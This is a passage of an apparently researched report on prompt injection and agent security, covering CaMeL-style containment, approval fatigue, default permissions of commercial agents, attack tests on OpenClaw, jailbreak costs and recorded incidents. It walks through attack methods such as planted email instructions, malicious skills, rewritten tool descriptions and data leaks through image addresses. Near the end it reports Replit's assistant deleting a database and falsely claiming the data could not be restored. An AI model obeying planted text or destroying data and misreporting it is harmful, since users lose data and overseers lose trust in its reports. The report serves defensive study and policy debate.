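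An attacker who has planted text in Priya's message could use it to tell the assistant to search for salary records. This fails because the planning model never receives the text and the program contains no such search. The attacker could instead supply a false address for Priya. The quarantined model may well return that address, but the interpreter records that it came from an email, and the policy stops the contract from being sent there. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledges that his own design missed this second attack because it protected the plan but not the data passing through it.

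The original theft, in which the employee only wanted a summary of the night's messages, becomes impossible. A plan for a summary has no step that searches files or sends mail, so the stranger's paragraph cannot cause either action. This would hold even if the quarantined model followed every hostile instruction it read.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL controls actions and the movement of data, but it can't ensure that the second model's answers are true. The stranger's paragraph could still cause the summary to omit a complaint. CaMeL also treats the employee's request as fully trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of the design's main gaps for companies. If she pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planning model treats it as if she had written it.

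Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's data tracking can also leak secrets. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if a step that depends on a secret changes it. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some amount by leaving a variable unchanged, because the unchanged variable still counts as public. CaMeL also retries failed programs through a loop that its tracker doesn't cover. Each retry can reveal whether a policy blocked the previous attempt, and someone who can repeat the process could extract a whole secret one bit at a time. An attacker would first need some influence over the program to exploit either leak, and CaMeL's design makes that difficult. Garby and colleagues built a replacement, with an agent called Randori, and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such leaks.

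Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such rules. The policies also can't express some rules, because each policy checks a single action as it happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. The paper's extension checks the whole plan against such rules before anything runs, and returns a faulty plan to the model for repair.

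### What strict tracking costs

The paper that introduced CaMeL claims, in a passage Willison quotes, that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office and banking tasks while outsiders plant instructions. In a separate test, Garby and colleagues got less favourable results. They ran CaMeL on sixteen banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policies. The table combines their results for the two models they tried with both CaMeL and Randori.

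| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, policies on | 67 of 96 | 2 of 864 |

Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish. Even so, planning before reading stopped over 99% of the attacks on its own, mostly because the attacker needed a tool that the plan didn't contain. The policies stopped the rest, but they nearly halved the number of tasks completed. AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, so an attacker who studied CaMeL might find more ways past the plan, which would make the policies more important.

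*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across the whole benchmark. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 and let a small number of attacks through. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their test, so CaMeL might do better under other conditions. Even so, two separate groups found that CaMeL's strictest form failed most of the tasks.

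Randori did better because its planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before reading any. Advance approval also explains its two failures. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false bill. Without advance approval, Randori blocked the attack, but it also could not have paid a genuine bill from a file.

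Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to contain, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about forty branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

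They also remained vulnerable to an attack the researchers call branch steering. An advertiser can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicks on it because its plan includes dismissing cookie notices. A policy can't easily prevent this because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas a command such as "send this file to this address" has a fixed meaning that software can check.

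### Simpler designs and the work they exclude

Developers can get some of CaMeL's protection without its tracking. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions. Each one rules out some tasks the agent could otherwise do.

| Pattern | How it works | Work it makes difficult or impossible | What an attacker can still do |
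|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Summarising mail, or any request the developer didn't foresee | Very little through outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Jobs where one result determines the next action | Alter the content of a planned action, such as an email's text |
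| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Comparing documents with one another | Get its own document wrongly classified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads without tools | Jobs where the planner must react to what a text says | Falsify the information that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Jobs that nobody can specify beforehand | Falsify data, unless policies also check it |
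| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request | Plant instructions in the data the model retrieves |

A florist who wants a chatbot to send customers a link to their last order could use an action selector without losing any functionality. An office assistant needs one of the more flexible designs, which protect it less. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender requests. Even if the assistant commits in advance to reading the message, searching the mailbox and replying, hidden instructions in the message can make it search for something more sensitive and encode the result in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful user who checked the draft could miss it.

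Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs instead.

Meta's Rule of Two is easier to apply because it concerns what an agent can do, not its internal design. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injections, an unsupervised agent should be able to do at most two of three things in any session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

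Meta shows three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or need a person's approval to send messages to anyone but trusted recipients. The first option fails if a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's message, or if someone takes over the colleague's account. The second rules out most office work. The rule excludes any assistant that reads mail from anyone, searches the company's files and answers outsiders without a person's approval. Meta admits that some of the most sought-after uses are of this kind.

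Meta also warns that the rule doesn't stop agents from making ordinary mistakes or false statements. For agents that need all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to some decisions than to others.

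Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen fifty or more requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval. Even if people are several times more careful with their own data, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

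A request also may not show enough information to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name looks normal, but nothing in the request shows what the report contains.

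One study tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe actions. With a conventional request, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done reduced this to 32.5%. Organising the same facts into a statement of the consequences reduced it to 24.2%, although the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the conventional request, and the volunteers also refused slightly more of the safe actions. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had much more reason to stay alert than an office worker who sees one dangerous request in a thousand.

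Many people stop reviewing an agent's requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was too obscure to judge, such as a short command that runs a script without showing its contents. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust in the agent, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

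### What can replace a click

One remedy is to ask for approval less often, provided the software still asks about the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who grow more likely to approve with each request. When the software asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attackers succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions it allowed without asking. The paper assumed the level of fatigue, so the exact figure means little. Its result on split payments is more solid. Attackers who divided one large payment into many small ones always succeeded when the limit applied to each payment separately, and never when it applied to the total.

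Users could also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a software background can write such rules in plain language. It cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated reviewer they can't inspect. A permission granted in advance may also not suit a later situation. For example, a user who lets an agent reply to customers may not want it to reply to one who is suing the company.

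Automated review is now the main replacement for human review. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's auto mode, which checks both incoming text and outgoing actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, clearly more than the testers did. But a model that judges whether an action looks dangerous can be wrong, unlike a rule that forbids mail to unknown addresses. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

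Hossain and colleagues tested a check, closer to CaMeL's, that records where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of the moments when an agent was about to break the user's instructions. Blocking the detected actions reduced the share of attempts in which one agent did something unsafe from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little effect on its legitimate work.

### What widely used agents had adopted

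*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agents in commercial or public use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, fifteen asked for approval during a task, and fourteen accepted written rules. None offered the labelling of trusted and untrusted data that CaMeL depends on.

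Some written rules offer less protection than they appear to. Claude Code and Cursor let users put instructions in a text file that the model reads and is supposed to follow. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because an injection that deceives the model can also make it ignore the file.

The survey also found no agent that used a model to compare each action with the user's intentions, but some agents now do. Claude Code's auto mode makes this comparison, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% with automated review.

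Companies have therefore adopted the measures that interrupt users least. Wang and colleagues see the popularity of approval and access limits as evidence that human involvement works better than the automated defences researchers prefer, but the survey shows only what companies think their customers will accept. A company might reject CaMeL because it completes too few tasks, even if it is much safer.

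### Manageable for some jobs, exposed for others

Containment is the best evidence for the view that the risk is manageable. A program that plans its steps before it reads can already prevent the theft of the contract and still give the employee her summary, even with a model that any stranger can fool. When a task's steps follow from the user's request, as they do here, the design claim can be true without the product being dangerous.

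Protective software also need not reduce usefulness as much as CaMeL does. SecureClaw and Randori each completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and let few attacks through. CaMeL evidently failed some tasks because of the way it enforces its rules, which engineers can improve.

Other tasks require the agent to act on an outsider's words. Examples include "Pay the bill in this file", "send the customer what she asks for", and OpenAI's example of an instruction to avoid, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Data tracking can show that a bank account number came from an untrusted file, but so would the number on a genuine bill. Garby and colleagues point out that four separately built systems all ran into this limit. Someone has to judge whether the bill is genuine, and if the user has delegated that judgement to the model, the outcome depends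 on how well the model resists deception.

For these tasks, people who say that useful agents are exposed are largely right. Better engineering won't remove the conflict, because the user wants the agent to act on text that may be false. The software can still limit the damage from each mistake. A daily limit on total payments caps the loss at an amount the company has chosen, even if the agent pays a false bill, and a delay before each payment gives someone time to cancel it. Confidential information is harder to protect this way, because a single message can reveal all of it and nobody can take it back.

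## How safe the default settings are

A sandbox or an approval step protects users only if it is on, and many users never open the settings menu. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four agents, where possible at their recommended default settings, because a typical user runs them that way. They argue that choosing stricter settings takes expert knowledge, and that a product should be reasonably secure without it.

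Widely used agents differ a great deal in what they do before anyone adjusts them, even when the same company makes them.

### What the main agents do out of the box

ChatGPT can connect to a user's outside accounts, such as email or file storage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* described four levels of permission. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. At the second, it reads freely but asks before making changes. The third lets it take low-risk actions without asking, and the fourth lets it do everything the connected app supports. The third level applies unless the user, the workplace or the app has set a different one.

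The safety of this default depends on which actions count as low risk. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, editing a file, buying something or sharing sensitive information may need more review. If the mail assistant worked this way, it could probably follow the stranger's instructions to search for the contract without asking anyone, and the employee would depend on the check on the outgoing email.

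OpenAI chose a stricter default for the agents that companies build and share with staff. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, these agents ask before every action that changes something in a connected app, though for some apps the builder can switch this to "Never ask". The builder can also connect the agent to a shared account so that colleagues don't have to log in. If that account belongs to a manager, a junior employee might reach the manager's files through the agent, which would make the agent a confused deputy even with no outside attacker. OpenAI recommends creating a separate account for the agent and limiting what it can access.

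Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September, work around the clock and can use more than 4,000 apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that they start with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and that users can add their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check that runs before a Dot acts. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes is separate from the user's device unless the user connects the two.

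When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, but its tools are read-only during that time. This default largely removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, when the user is least likely to be watching. But Dots also carry context between conversations, so a planted instruction that a Dot reads overnight might influence it the next morning, when it can send messages again. The approval rules would then have to stop the damage.

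The table compares these defaults with those of Claude Code and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, both discussed earlier, and with those of OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers.

| Agent | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (programming) | An automated reviewer, on most individual and team plans | The user's machine; sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder |
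| Atlas agent (browser) | The user, for emails and purchases | Websites, including accounts the user has left logged in |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | OpenAI's software for low-risk actions; the user may have to confirm others | The connected accounts |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | The user, for every change to a connected app | The connected apps, sometimes through a shared account |
| Dots (personal) | Built-in rules and a separate check, with the user approving some actions | Their own computer and browser, and the connected apps |
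| OpenClaw (personal) | Mostly the model | The user's files, command line and accounts, with no sandbox |

Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily make a default safer, since Anthropic's auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A company that leaves its workspace agents on "Always ask" might be safer if the agents asked less often and its staff read the requests.

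### What agents keep and what users add

Agents also differ in what they store. ChatGPT agent operates its own browser, and OpenAI keeps the screenshots and browsing history until the user deletes them. OpenAI doesn't capture passwords that users type while controlling that browser themselves. But a screenshot of an open mailbox can contain far more private information than the task required, and screenshots accumulate by default.

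OpenClaw and similar agents keep their memory in text files of daily notes and longer-term lessons. When the notes grow too long, the agent condenses them. Pirch and colleagues warn that a mistake or a planted falsehood can survive this step and influence the agent's behaviour long afterwards.

Users extend these agents with add-ons called skills, and online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Reviewing a skill before installation is harder than reviewing an ordinary program, because a skill consists mostly of written advice on how to reach a goal. The model chooses which tools to use while running the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time. Some skills also include their own programs.

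Commercial agents have a similar gap. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover tools connected through MCP, so adding such a tool can weaken the default protection even if the user changes no security settings.

### Sixteen attacks on OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. Within about five months it had become one of the most popular projects on the software-sharing site GitHub, and people had catalogued more than 100 security flaws in it, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is designed to have as little code as possible, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper.

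The researchers installed each agent on a virtual machine and restored the machine to the same clean state before every attack. They used monitoring software to record what the agent did to the system instead of relying on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries. Some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature, so the table shows each agent's successes out of the attacks that did apply.

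| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and programs run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
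| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test, although its developers had published a threat model and built some policy enforcement. Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between the documented plans and the code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit detected one dangerous programming command only when it was written in one particular layout.

The sandboxing results are the most encouraging. All five of these attacks worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only two of fifteen attempts worked on the other three agents. Nanobot got a perfect score, but its sandbox is also off by default. The researchers switched it on, as the project's documentation recommends. A user who leaves it off would get a less secure agent than the one in the table.

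Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. In the other, the attacker got the agent to message an outsider. None of the agents had a way to keep one user's session private from another's.

These attacks came either from a malicious skill or from someone who already had permission to chat with the agent. A person who installs no skills and shares the agent with nobody would avoid many of them in this form, but an office where ten people share one agent would still be exposed. The tests used an April version of OpenClaw, and Pirch and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all four developers, so later versions may be safer.

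The choice of model made a large difference to OpenClaw. The main tests used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks still worked. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped just one more attack than Qwen. Pirch and colleagues conclude that agents can't rely on a model's refusals, but the OpenClaw result shows that a more resistant model can partly make up for weak software. That result doesn't show how much protection would remain against a determined attacker, because the team did not adapt the failed attacks on OpenClaw to GPT-5.5.

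### What operating systems already do

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a computer user who may be careless or deceived. Windows and Linux don't let a user's program overwrite the core of the system just because the user clicked on the wrong file. The software that runs an agent should likewise enforce limits, whatever commands the model outputs.

Agent developers can adopt sandboxes and network filters with little change, but other remedies need adapting. An operating system gives each program its own area of memory, whereas all four agents put the output of every tool into one shared text. Developers could instead run each tool in a fresh session that contains only the data it needs. They could also require skills to declare their permissions, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill could not read email. Logs that can be added to but not erased would make it harder for an attacker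 to hide what happened.

Each of the four agents has some of these protections, and Pirch and colleagues think developers could improve security just by combining them. This supports the view that much of the risk is ordinary. It also strengthens the claim about default settings, since the best-known agent shipped without protections that its competitors had.

That choice did not obviously make OpenClaw less popular. In May 2026 it had about 366,000 stars on GitHub, which measure interest more than use, while the security-focused IronClaw had about 12,000. OpenClaw had a head start and more features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of security. But it gives little reason to hope that customers will push developers towards safer defaults.

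Pirch and colleagues also write that some abilities of agents remain "insecure by design". They don't list these abilities, but they seem to mean acting on text that mixes data with instructions, which is the weakness behind the design claim. They therefore recommend tracking where text came from and checking actions outside the model, much as CaMeL does.

### Settings that change the model's behaviour

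Some settings affect safety even though nobody presents them as safety settings. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the full report of the Cisco study of 15 models, reports tests of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. In that mode, the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, the success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% for attackers who could adapt over a conversation, and from 34.15% to 23.98% for single prompts.

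The study averaged about 97 conversations per model, with several attacks in each. Even if each conversation counts only once, a gap of 45 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the result comes from one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general. Conley and Chang also deliberately included prompts that tend to work, and they tested the models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products, where both rates may be much lower.

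It is less clear whether customers get the weaker mode by default. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* calls the non-reasoning mode the default, but Conley and Chang describe it only as one of two configurations. Either way, a company might choose it for quicker or cheaper answers without knowing that it is less safe. Cisco knew of no public benchmark or model documentation that reported a safety effect this large from a setting, and it wants developers to publish such information. Cisco also concludes that protection has to move outside the model, but it sells security products that work there. Its request for disclosure is easier to accept than that conclusion, because customers would benefit from disclosure whichever products they bought.

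Customers can't adjust some safeguards, so their only choice is which model to use. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared four leading models by how much it cost to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200.

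FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model, built from publicly documented methods, and found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. It didn't try more complex attacks that adapt as they go, so $14,200 is a lower limit for this kind of search, and a cleverer attacker might pay less. The costs also assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and the test didn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. According to FAR.AI, the two models that withstood the attacks had several independent layers of protection, and defences against every weakness it found were already in use elsewhere in the industry.

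These safeguards mostly protect people other than the user. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the weakest default, so one company's strict default does little good if another company's model gives the same help for $58.

### Secure by default as a duty

Since 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad have urged software makers to ship products that are "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks with little or no configuration and at no extra charge. Makers have traditionally published guides to tightening security, but the agencies would prefer guides to loosening it that explain the risk of removing each protection. In an October 2023 revision, the agencies stated that the guidance also applies to makers of AI systems, though no company is required to follow it.

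OpenAI's permission levels partly fit the idea of safe defaults. The account-wide selector doesn't offer "Allow all actions", and users who choose that level for an individual app see a warning about elevated risk. OpenClaw, by contrast, runs without a sandbox unless the user adds one.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of products with digital elements to supply them in a secure default configuration and to let users restore it. Makers and business customers can agree otherwise for tailor-made products. The Act as adopted applies in full from December 11, 2027, but the duty to report actively exploited flaws began on September 11, 2026.

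The Act covers devices and software that can connect to a network or another device and are supplied commercially in the EU. This would normally include a programming agent or an AI browser that users install, along with any of the maker's online services that the product needs to work. A service that runs entirely on a company's servers generally falls outside the Act, so an agent such as Dots, which people can use through an installed app or a website, is harder to classify. Free and open-source software is largely exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, so the Act may have the least effect on projects like OpenClaw, whose defaults performed worst in the tests.

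It is also unclear what counts as a secure default when a product's model will sometimes follow instructions from outsiders. The Act requires products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Read literally, this could rule out any agent open to prompt injection. But the requirements apply on the basis of a risk assessment, so they could also be read as requiring the maker to show that its default permissions limit what an injection can achieve. That reading fits the engineering definition of safety better, and makers could comply with it.

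Testing rules are vague too. Conley and Chang point out that the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance call for tests against attackers without specifying whether the attacker gets one prompt or a whole conversation. In their study, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single prompts and 73.35% of the time in conversations. A company could therefore satisfy a rule meant to reveal the higher rate by reporting only the lower one.

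### Who should bear the burden

The OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues around the time of GPT-4, divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that builds the model into a product, and the user. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to let the agent buy things, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for each direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, but they don't settle which one.

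Meta's personal agent, Muse, has produced two disputes over whether a user had given permission. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that when the YouTuber Matt Robb asked Muse to sell some items, it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb first thought Muse had acted without permission, then realised he had chosen "allow always" for a message that contained the address. In the other case, the columnist Jason Aten found that Muse could read all his text messages, although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Aten answered that even if he had clicked something by mistake, a design that surprises people this way is bad.

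There is a reasonable case for holding users responsible. Only Robb knew whether he wanted strangers to have his address, and an agent that checked every message with him would have saved him little work. Adults can choose to accept a risk for convenience. Strict defaults can also backfire if tired users start approving everything automatically.

Users need to be informed before they can accept a risk, and a seller who chooses "allow always" is not told that his address will go to every bidder. The phone industry had the same problem with app permissions, and Pirch and colleagues expect it to recur with agents unless permissions are specific and tied to behaviour that users can observe. Privacy International, a campaign group, asks for both adequate user controls and security as a core design principle. Controls without good design leave users to discover the risks themselves. *Tom's Guide*'s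 "7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot" is useful to people who read technology magazines, but most customers of a mass-market product will never see it.

Companies that deploy agents can set some limits better than users can. A law firm knows which files are confidential, and it can employ someone to read the documentation. But an administrator may misjudge what a control covers. OpenAI warns that restricting an app's live actions doesn't necessarily restrict information that ChatGPT retrieves from a synced copy. Shavit and colleagues suggest that responsibility should vary with the setting. A doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using one at home, where the app's maker would bear more of it.

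The product's maker should be mainly responsible for the defaults, because it chooses them for everyone, can see which ones cause trouble, and can correct a bad one for millions of people in one update. Better defaults did much to make SQL injection rare, without every shop owner having to learn how databases work. The model's developer should tell product makers how settings such as reasoning affect safety, since they can't easily find this out themselves. The developer also has to provide the protection against jailbreaks, because the user may be the attacker and have no reason to choose a stricter setting.

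Deploying companies and users would then be responsible for the protections they knowingly remove. This would be fair only if they were told the consequences when making the choice. If Muse had asked Robb whether to send his home address to anyone who made an offer, he would have been responsible for his answer.

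## What harm has been recorded so far

Researchers have shown dozens of ways to make an agent act against its user, but few reports include an identified victim and a loss. Such attacks may seldom work outside a laboratory, criminals may have had easier ways to make money, or victims may not have noticed. To choose between these explanations, readers have to distinguish between staged attacks, real attempts and actual losses, and identify who or what caused each case: an outsider whose text the model followed, a user who wanted to do harm, or the model itself.

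### Attacks staged by researchers

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs built a tool that offered AI assistants a "random fact of the day". SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts that the tool behaved harmlessly at first, then changed its own description, which the agent reads. The new description contained an instruction to send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker's number. The agent did this through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so the user never saw a request to approve the malicious tool.

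Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported further demonstrations in July 2026, when four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days. One attack targeted Claude's Chrome extension, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

News coverage sometimes fails to distinguish a demonstrated attack from an actual theft. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, in which an outsider submits a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions through a company's web form. When an employee asks Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry, the agent looks up sensitive records and leaks them through the address of an image. A mail assistant could fail in much the same way. The article presents ForcedLeak as a real incident but names no company that lost data, so it is evidence of a serious flaw but doesn't establish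 that anyone exploited it to steal data.

### What Google found on the public web

Anyone can search public web pages for prompt injections, and in April 2026 Google published the results of such a search. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's own model, Gemini, to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it fitted the surrounding text, and people checked the results.

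The researchers needed the second step because most of the pages they first found were articles about prompt injection. Much of what remained was mild. Some authors had hidden joke instructions telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others told assistants what to include in a summary, promoted their own business over competitors, or asked AI agents to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

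Google also found a few injections meant to steal data, and several meant to make an agent delete every file on the user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Researchers had published much more advanced ways to steal data in 2025, but Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted them.

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple their number in a year. It gave no absolute counts, so the rise may have started from a very small base. Google also didn't explain whether it had adjusted for the size of its monthly snapshots, and a larger snapshot would contain more injections.

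The search could not show whether any agent followed an injected instruction. It didn't cover most social media, anything behind a login, or email, where an attacker would reach the mail assistant. Someone who wants one law firm's files has no reason to publish the attack on a website. A search for stock phrases could also miss an injection worded like an ordinary user request, the kind Ye and colleagues found effective.

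SmarterArticles cites a much steeper rise reported by the security company Check Point, whose detections of injections from outsiders grew about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. The detected injections did not necessarily succeed, and Google's experience suggests that many could be harmless text about injections. Both measurements show an increase but give little idea of its size.

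### Malicious add-ons

Add-ons offer attackers a more direct route, because the user installs the attacker's text. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, two registries of ordinary code, and from collections of agent skills and MCP servers (programs that connect models to tools).

Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injections or hostile instructions in a tool's description, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained such injections or instructions, none ran code on installation or loading, and 44% told the agent to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss a harmful skill that consists only of persuasive text.

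These are shares of components that Ox had already flagged, not of all add-ons, so they don't show how likely a user is to pick a bad one. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), the security company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, about one in 300. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from a single marketplace and confirmed through human review that 76 were malicious, almost one in 50. Ox, ESET and Snyk all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry. Their definitions of "malicious" may also differ, and one marketplace may be much worse than another.

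Ox's more useful finding may be that buyers can check little about MCP servers. It could identify who owned the source code for only 70% of them, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can verify the code. 82%, presumably of the flagged servers, were already malicious in the first version Ox saw, so a customer watching for suspicious updates would have had no clean version to compare them with.

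A malicious skill in a marketplace, even a popular one, is only an attempt at harm until somebody installs it and the agent follows its instructions. The number of malicious skills on offer is a poor guide to how often that happens.

### Losses with a known victim

The best-documented losses did not start with text written by an outsider. In 2025, Replit's programming assistant deleted a database that held more than 1,200 records about executives, according to Help Net Security. The assistant's claim that nobody could restore the data was false, so the lasting damage was smaller than the claim suggested.

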